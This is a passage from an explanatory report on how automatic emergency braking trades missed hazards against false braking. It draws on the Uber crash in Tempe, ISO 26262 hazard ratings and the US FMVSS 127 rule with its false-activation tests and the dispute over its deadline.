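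Neither score shows a developer which detector to choose in these cases. Provost and Fawcett recommend plotting all the curves together and drawing their convex hull, the tightest outward-bulging boundary around them. A setting below this boundary is never the best choice, however the developer weighs missed hazards against unnecessary stops. To use this method for road obstacles, researchers would have to publish whole curves, ideally ones that count braking decisions.

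### How much worse is a miss?

The main argument for catching as many hazards as possible is that a collision is usually far worse than a needless stop. Taylor and colleagues add that a miss goes unnoticed while the car is driving. A driver notices phantom braking and may report it, but nobody learns that the detector overlooked a tyre if the car happens to pass beside it. Developers who rely on complaints will therefore hear more about false alarms than about misses.

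Many false alarms are acceptable in some machines because the consequences are so minor. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of lift doors that fail to close because a sensor wrongly detects a person. Passengers can almost always take the stairs instead.

On a motorway, however, a needless stop can itself cause a collision. If one needless stop in 500 led to a crash as bad as the one braking was meant to prevent, a miss could be at most 500 times as bad as a needless stop. That would rule out the 95% setting in the invented motorway example, because that setting makes sense only if a miss is at least 570 times as bad. The real risk from a needless stop depends on how hard the car brakes and how closely others follow. Investigators identified no collisions from Tesla's cruise-control slowdowns, whereas the reports about Daimler's trucks included 24 crashes.

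The other argument for fewer false alarms is that drivers may switch off a system that gives too many, and it can't prevent collisions while it is off. Suppose one system catches 99% of hazards but half its users disable it because of false alarms, while another catches 80% and only a tenth disable it. Across all the cars, the first responds to 49.5% of hazards and the second to 72%. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* reports that pilots' trust in a system that automatically steers aircraft away from the ground depended on keeping false alarms very rare. This argument is weaker for AEB that drivers can't turn off, although carmakers have cited false activations in objecting to the US rule.

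How dangerous a miss is also depends on whether someone else might notice the hazard. A robotaxi has no driver to catch what the system misses, so a developer could reasonably choose a lower threshold for it than for a driver-assistance system with the same sensors.

### Hazard ratings

Engineers can compare such errors using ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, which assigns each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). They rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid harm. Together, the ratings give a level from A to D, or no special safety level if the risk is low enough. D applies only when all three ratings are at their worst, and improving one rating by one step lowers the level by one. A higher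 level requires more rigorous development and testing.

*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) rates a false alarm ASIL B and an undetected hazard ASIL D. The system it describes uses a vision-language model, a program that interprets images and text, to check the road once or twice a second, and can hand control to a backup system. The ASIL B rating therefore applies to an unnecessary handover, which may be less dangerous than a sudden stop.

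The two-level difference supports the view that misses are worse, but it can't be used to set $\lambda$, because the levels don't measure how much worse they are. Runwal and colleagues set goals of at least 80% precision and 90% recall. They would need to favour recall if there were no main driving system to catch what the observer misses. Because there is one, they consider unnecessary handovers more disruptive than misses it can handle, even though they gave misses the higher rating.

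Their model doesn't meet both goals. On still images, 82.8% of its alarms were correct, but it caught only 47.0% of the anomalies. On video, it caught 77.3% of the hazards, but only 37.8% of its alarms were correct. The 82.8% also depends on how common anomalies were in the test set, where 79% of the images showed one. The model wrongly flagged 168 of the 447 normal images. At that rate, if only one image in 100 showed an anomaly, about 1% of its alarms would be correct.

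### Guaranteeing limits on both errors

The available guarantees often cover only one of the two errors, missed hazards or unnecessary stops. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) studies a monitor that raises an alarm when another road user's behaviour is much more dangerous than the car predicted. The monitor draws $M$ possible outcomes from the car's predictions and ranks them by danger. It raises an alarm if the actual outcome is at least as dangerous as all but the $n$ most dangerous of them.

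Suppose a monitor should detect outcomes in the most dangerous 10% of the predicted range, and it draws 20 samples. If it raises an alarm only when the actual outcome is at least as bad as every sample, the method guarantees a false positive rate of at most 12.2% but a miss rate of at most 87.8%. If it ignores the four worst samples, the limits become 95.7% for false positives and 4.3% for misses. The two limits always add up to 100%, so lowering one raises the other.

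Farid and colleagues point out that this is a limit of their analysis, not of the monitor, which had low rates of both errors in their experiments. A developer could measure both rates on test drives but could not use this method to prove that both will stay low.

Later work avoids the problem by allowing a third answer, "undecided". *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (2024) calculates how much indecision is needed to meet chosen limits on both errors. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) studies how to meet both limits while leaving as few cases undecided as possible. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) gives a procedure for choosing the two thresholds from labelled examples and proves that the procedure controls both errors.

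Suppose the car in the motorway example stops only when the detector's score is above the 80% threshold and drives on only when it is below the 99% threshold. It then stops needlessly in 0.08% of harmless encounters and dismisses 1% of hazards, and no single threshold could achieve both. However, 19% of the hazards and about 4.6% of the harmless encounters fall between the two thresholds, and a moving car can't leave them undecided for long.

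### The crash in Tempe

Uber's test cars responded to possible emergencies by waiting. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of them killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash.

Uber had programmed the car not to brake for one second after it detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. The company told investigators it was worried about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over in that time, but the car gave no warning that the second had begun.

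If the danger remained, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | What happened | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | 71 km/h |
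| 5.2 | Lidar classified her as an unknown, stationary object | 72 km/h |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification changed repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object | 72 km/h |
| 2.6 | Lidar classified her as a bicycle, which the system soon expected to continue along the next lane | 72 km/h |
| 1.5 | The system placed an unknown object partly in the car's path and planned to steer around it | 70 km/h |
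| 1.2 | The system recognised an emergency, and the one-second delay began | 70 km/h |
| 0.2 | The delay ended; the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | 65 km/h |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer | 63 km/h |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough. But the system discarded the record of her movement each time it changed her classification, and it didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It therefore didn't predict that she would enter the car's path. A test that counts detected obstacles could have scored this as a success.

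If Uber had removed only the delay, the car would have sounded its alert and begun to slow gradually a second earlier. It would not have braked hard, because when it recognised the emergency, preventing the collision already required more braking than Uber's limits allowed. If Uber had also let it brake to soften the impact, the impact speed would have fallen only from 63 to about 56 km/h by a rough calculation, because another limit controlled how quickly the braking force could build up. Without that limit, braking at a full 7 m/s² from the same moment would have reduced it to about 28 km/h. Predicting the pedestrian's path a few seconds earlier would have made far more difference than any of these changes.

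Volvo's own AEB might also have prevented the crash, but it was off whenever Uber's system was driving. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported the board's preliminary finding that emergency braking was disabled under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The final report gives other reasons for turning off Volvo's system. Volvo's radar could interfere with Uber's, and the brakes had no way to choose between commands from the two systems. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its AEB avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

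The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. The board accepted that briefly suppressing an action can be technically reasonable in an experimental system expected to raise false alarms. But it found that not braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk, as did turning off Volvo's system without fully replacing it.

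Uber may have had reason to worry about needless braking. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The report doesn't attribute these to false alarms, and cars with human drivers also get hit from behind. Uber's mistake was to reduce false alarms by relying on an operator who might not be watching.

After the crash, Uber gradually removed the delay, let the car brake to reduce the severity of an impact, and kept Volvo's AEB on. It reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was driving the cars only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), so this report doesn't show that the same settings would have worked at the speed of the Tempe crash.

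### Reducing both errors

Better perception can reduce both missed hazards and unnecessary stops, because it leaves the car with fewer doubtful cases. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, Uber's later software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. Because the software recognised the hazard before there was an emergency, the car no longer needed a low threshold for emergency braking.

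A graded braking response reduces the harm from both errors, even with the same sensors. *Vision Zero* (2019) argues that AEB has to miss more hazards because needless last-second stops are dangerous. The paper proposes a system that brakes earlier and limits how abruptly the braking changes. A false alarm would then be less likely to jolt the driver or surprise the driver behind, so developers could choose a lower threshold and use the system at high speed. This reasoning is based on the system's design rather than on a measured reduction in crashes.

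The cost calculation supports it. Suppose that on the invented motorway the car can also slow down gently, with these costs in needless stops:

| Action | Cost if there is a hazard | Cost if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 100 | 0 |
| Slow gently | 20 | 0.05 |
| Stop hard | 0 | 1 |

Slowing has a lower expected loss than driving on once the probability of a hazard exceeds about 0.06%, and stopping has a lower expected loss than slowing above about 4.5%. If the car could only drive on or stop, it would stop at about 1%. Adding the option to slow therefore lets the car respond to much weaker evidence while making fewer hard stops. *CATWAY* (2026) uses the same approach for robots that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. Its example assigns a loss of 20 to carrying out an unsafe instruction and a loss of 2 to asking about it.

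The benefit shrinks if drivers dislike the slowdowns. If the penalty for gentle slowing were 0.5 instead of 0.05, it would be the best choice only when the probability of a hazard is between about 0.6% and 2.4%. Many of the Tesla complaints were about slowdowns well short of a full stop, so a car that slows for every weak signal could lose its driver's trust. A warning is less disruptive than braking but helps only if someone has time to act on it, and in Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

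Driving more slowly gives the car more time to check an alarm. At 45 mph (72 km/h), a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 29 metres to stop, even if it brakes immediately. At 25 mph, it can wait a second before braking and still stop within about 20 metres. A persistence filter that would be dangerous at the higher speed may therefore be acceptable at the lower one, where a collision from behind is also likely to be less severe. Slower driving also makes the journey longer, and a car travelling at 25 mph on a motorway would be a hazard.

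## What the rules require on false activation

Regulations limit how carmakers can balance missed hazards against unnecessary stops. In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) sets the AEB requirements for light vehicles. It has a long series of tests for avoiding collisions and two short ones for false activation, and it sets no limit on how often a car may brake needlessly in ordinary driving.

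In its answer to carmakers who petitioned against the rule, NHTSA (2024) describes a false positive as AEB braking when no crash is imminent, such as when there is no real obstacle. The standard itself limits how much a car may brake in two situations where it has no reason to, but doesn't define a false activation.

### The collisions a car must avoid

The false activation tests make sense only alongside the collision tests, which push carmakers in the opposite direction. The eCFR text lists these:

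| Target | Speed of the car being tested |
|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle | 10 to 80 km/h, or 70 to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes |
| Vehicle moving at 20 km/h | 40 to 80 km/h, or 70 to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes |
| Vehicle 12 to 40 metres ahead that brakes at 0.3 to 0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h |
| Pedestrian dummy crossing, standing or walking along the road | From 10 km/h up to 50 to 65 km/h, depending on the test |

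Some of the pedestrian tests take place in the dark, and in one, a child dummy steps out from behind two parked vehicles. The car must not touch the target in any of them.

A car fails if it touches the target even once. Carmakers asked NHTSA to accept, for example, five successes in seven runs, but NHTSA refused. It also set no limit on the number of runs. A car that avoids the target 99% of the time has only a 61% chance of completing 50 runs without contact. To have a 95% chance, it would have to avoid the target about 99.9% of the time. Carmakers that want to be sure of passing therefore have a strong incentive to make the system sensitive.

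### The steel plate and the gap between two cars

The false activation rule forbids automatic braking that raises the car's peak deceleration 0.25 g or more above what the driver's own braking would produce. A deceleration of 0.25 g is about 2.5 m/s², which slows a car by nearly 9 km/h every second. Testers may leave adaptive cruise control on, so hard braking by cruise control would apparently count too.

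In the first test, a steel trench plate lies flat in the car's path. Road crews use such plates to cover holes, and cars are meant to drive over them. The plate is 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick, with its long side along the direction of travel. The test goes as follows:

1. The car approaches at 80 km/h in daylight. From five seconds before the plate, a distance of 111 metres, the driver holds the speed steady.
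2. If the car gives a collision warning, the driver releases the accelerator within half a second, unless cruise control is on.
3. In some runs the driver also brakes. The driver lifts off the accelerator 2.1 seconds before the plate, if no warning has come by then, and presses the brake 1.1 seconds before it, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g.
4. The run ends when the car crosses the front edge of the plate or stops short of it.

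The second test, called the pass-through, uses the same speed and much the same procedure, but the lane is empty. Two dummy vehicles stand 4.5 metres apart, one on each side of the lane, so a car 1.9 metres wide has about 1.3 metres to spare on each side. The car passes the test if it drives between them without braking too hard.

Both tests address known problems. NHTSA says steel plates have challenged some sensing technologies, presumably radar. The pass-through test resembles driving between parked cars in a city, and parked cars caused most of the false braking that Hiratsuka and colleagues inspected in their simulated system.

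The 0.25 g limit still allows noticeable braking. Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, wanted a limit of zero because passengers can feel 0.25 g and it may confuse the driver. NHTSA replied that very light braking is hard to distinguish from wind, tyre friction and engine drag, and is unlikely to cause a crash. But the rule limits how hard the car brakes, not how much speed it loses, so steady braking at 0.24 g could bring a car from 80 km/h to a stop in about 105 metres without exceeding the limit. The gentlest of the typical Tesla slowdowns averaged only about 0.15 g.

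### What the test track leaves out

The standard's test conditions remove many of the things that might make a car brake for nothing:

| Excluded from the tests | How it could cause false braking |
|---|---|
| Bridges, gantries and overhead signs | Metal structures reflect radar strongly, and drivers have reported braking at viaducts |
| Debris, loose pavement, large cracks and dips | A camera system may mistake odd-looking road for an obstacle |
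| Rain, fog and wet roads | Reflections and spray can confuse sensors |
| Low sun ahead or behind | Glare can blind a camera |
| Other objects within 7.4 metres of the car's path | The system may place a sign or barrier in the lane |

Shadows, which many Tesla drivers mentioned, are allowed, but a track with no bridges and nothing close to the car's path won't have many.

The test conditions are this clean because US law requires safety standards to be objective, and a test is hard to repeat if its result depends on a puddle or the position of the sun. Clean conditions also make the target easier to detect in the collision tests, and in the false activation tests they leave little except the plate or the two dummy vehicles that could cause a false activation.

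Neither kind of test includes unfamiliar debris, so the standard doesn't cover whether a car stops for a mattress or stops needlessly for a plastic bag. A car with an OOD detector that finds lost cargo but also flags shadows every day could still pass.

The plate comes closest to being an unexpected object. It would probably count as an obstacle under the labelling rules of Chan and colleagues, so a detector might well score better on a benchmark for flagging it, but a car that brakes hard for it fails FMVSS 127.

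### Passing a test is different from having a low rate

A car either passes or fails FMVSS 127, so the tests don't produce a false positive rate for braking. A few runs give little information about that rate, even in the tested situations. Suppose a car brakes falsely in one in ten encounters with a plate or a pass-through. If testers run each scenario once with the driver braking and once without, the car has a 66% chance of passing all four runs.

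The runs are even less informative about ordinary roads, because the four approaches together cover less than half a kilometre. Assuming that false activations occur at random, testers would have to drive a car about 300,000 kilometres without a false activation to be 95% confident that it brakes falsely less than once every 100,000 kilometres. Two cars could both pass the standard even if one brakes needlessly in traffic a thousand times as often as the other.

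NHTSA calls its false-activation tests "by no means comprehensive". Industry groups wanted them dropped for the same reason, arguing that two fixed scenarios are weak evidence of how a system behaves in real driving. They also argued that the tests add to the cost of testing and that current sensors no longer have the weaknesses the tests are meant to detect. NHTSA kept the tests as a minimum and to stop old faults from returning in new technology. The tests also exclude systems that pass the collision tests simply by braking for every strong reflection.

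One alternative NHTSA considered was to require cars to record key data whenever AEB cut their speed by more than 20 km/h. Investigators could then have used these records and the distance driven to estimate how often hard false activations occur. Volkswagen objected that judging whether the braking was justified would usually require camera images, which most current cars can't store. The supplier Bosch agreed that sensor records alone aren't enough to judge this. NHTSA left the requirement out but said it might consider wider changes to its rules on vehicle data recorders.

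It also rejected a proposal to have carmakers keep documents showing that they had followed recognised engineering standards, such as ISO 26262, to suppress false activations. Volkswagen supported the proposal, while Mitsubishi said no company could predict every false positive.

### UN Regulation 152 and the rating programmes

UN Regulation 152 applies to AEB in the European Union and elsewhere. According to NHTSA, it has a false reaction test much like the pass-through and adds scenarios on curved roads and in turns. In a bend, a parked car or a sign can be straight ahead even though the road leads away from it, so these scenarios check whether the system predicts the car's path correctly.

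Porsche asked NHTSA to adopt the UN tests. NHTSA agreed that curves and turns are relevant to real driving, but kept its own two tests, arguing that no regulation can cover every situation. That is true of any set of tests, but it doesn't explain why NHTSA's should leave out curves and turns.

Rating programmes may require even less. The Automotive Safety Council, a suppliers' group, told NHTSA that Euro NCAP has no false activation test because a carmaker could program a car to pass any particular one. A carmaker could also do this for the plate and pass-through tests, because their dimensions are public.

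FMVSS 127 doesn't use FPR95 or any other perception score. NHTSA's account of Regulation 152, Euro NCAP and its own rating programme describes tests of whole vehicles, and nothing in it suggests that they use such scores either. During the rulemaking, the carmaker FCA argued that a safety standard should judge only the vehicle that arrives at the test site, not how its maker developed it. A pixel score would be difficult to fit into such a system because testers would need access to the software's internal output, and a car that relies on radar might have no pixel scores to measure.

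### Will the standard cause more false braking?

Toyota, Volkswagen and the carmakers' main US association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, argued in petitions to NHTSA that the rule will cause more false activations. Toyota said that the high test speeds force a car to brake earlier, before it is clear what the driver ahead will do. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who may stop or change direction on their own.

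A calculation supports Toyota's reasoning. To stop before hitting a stationary vehicle, a car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at a constant rate $a$ must start braking at least $v/2a$ seconds before it would hit the vehicle. At 8 m/s², that is 0.7 seconds at 40 km/h and 1.4 seconds at 80 km/h. At the higher speed, the system must therefore decide twice as long before impact, when a collision is harder to predict. With the same sensors and software, earlier decisions should mean more mistakes, but the calculation doesn't show how many more.

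The carmakers offered little evidence that false braking would become more common. The Alliance submitted a simulation in which a car had to react within 0.35 seconds to avoid the child dummy, faster than a driver behind could respond. NHTSA replied that the simulation showed what might happen after sudden braking, not that false braking would increase. It called the objection largely speculative and said it knew of no data on the likely increase.

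NHTSA had little direct evidence either. It pointed to one car in its 2023 tests that wasn't designed for the standard but avoided contact in every scenario except some with a braking vehicle ahead. In those, it hit the target at about 5 km/h or less. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found that the share of vehicles avoiding a stopped target in every run at 70 km/h rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years. Neither result measures how often the same cars brake needlessly in traffic.

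In its cost-benefit analysis, NHTSA assumed that false positives would be as frequent under the rule as they are in current cars. It argued that this assumption hardly affects the conclusion, because the expected benefits are 17 to 21 times the costs. By the lower of its two estimates, additional false braking would have to cause about $5.8 billion in harm to cancel the net benefit. That margin is a strong reason to think the rule is worthwhile overall, but it isn't evidence that false braking will stay as frequent as it is now.

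NHTSA expects most carmakers to need only new software to meet the standard, with an extra radar sensor on about 5% of vehicles. Better software could reduce both missed and false braking. But software that merely brakes on weaker evidence would also help a car pass the collision tests, and the two false activation tests might not detect any resulting increase in false braking.

Toyota and Volkswagen suggested allowing the car to touch the target at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA calculated that, for pedestrians alone, this would mean one more death, three more serious injuries and 2,192 more minor injuries a year. Nobody estimated how many false activations the change would prevent, so its benefit could not be compared with those casualties.

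NHTSA and the Alliance also disagree about who should bear the risk of false activations. NHTSA plans to keep handling those not covered by its two tests through defect investigations and recalls, because these cases vary too much for a fixed test. The Alliance considers it unfair to require very sensitive systems and then recall cars for being too sensitive. NHTSA answers that the standard doesn't require false braking, and that the law makes carmakers fix unreasonable risks whatever their origin. In its 2024 rule, NHTSA warns that "excessive" false activations may count as a defect, but it doesn't give a rate that carmakers could design for.

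### The deadline may move to 2031

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation challenged the rule in court in January 2025. Its *Petition for Review* (2025) gives no grounds, so it adds no evidence on false braking. Harris, Cheatum and Brown report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026) that the court put the case on hold in February 2025 while the new administration reviewed the rule. On 23 March 2026, the Transportation Department told the court that it was preparing to propose a two-year extension.

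On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for most carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The 2029 date remains in force unless NHTSA adopts the proposal, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes the change sound final.

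NHTSA's reasons for the extension partly support the carmakers. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", and in early tests, 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. In 2024 the agency had cited test results as proof that carmakers could comply by 2029. But the new findings concern missed hazards and don't show that the standard would increase false braking. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group that had supported the false activation tests, called the extension "an unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

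NHTSA is also asking for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. Neither side could supply this data in 2024. Carmakers and the public have 60 days to respond after the proposal appears in the Federal Register.
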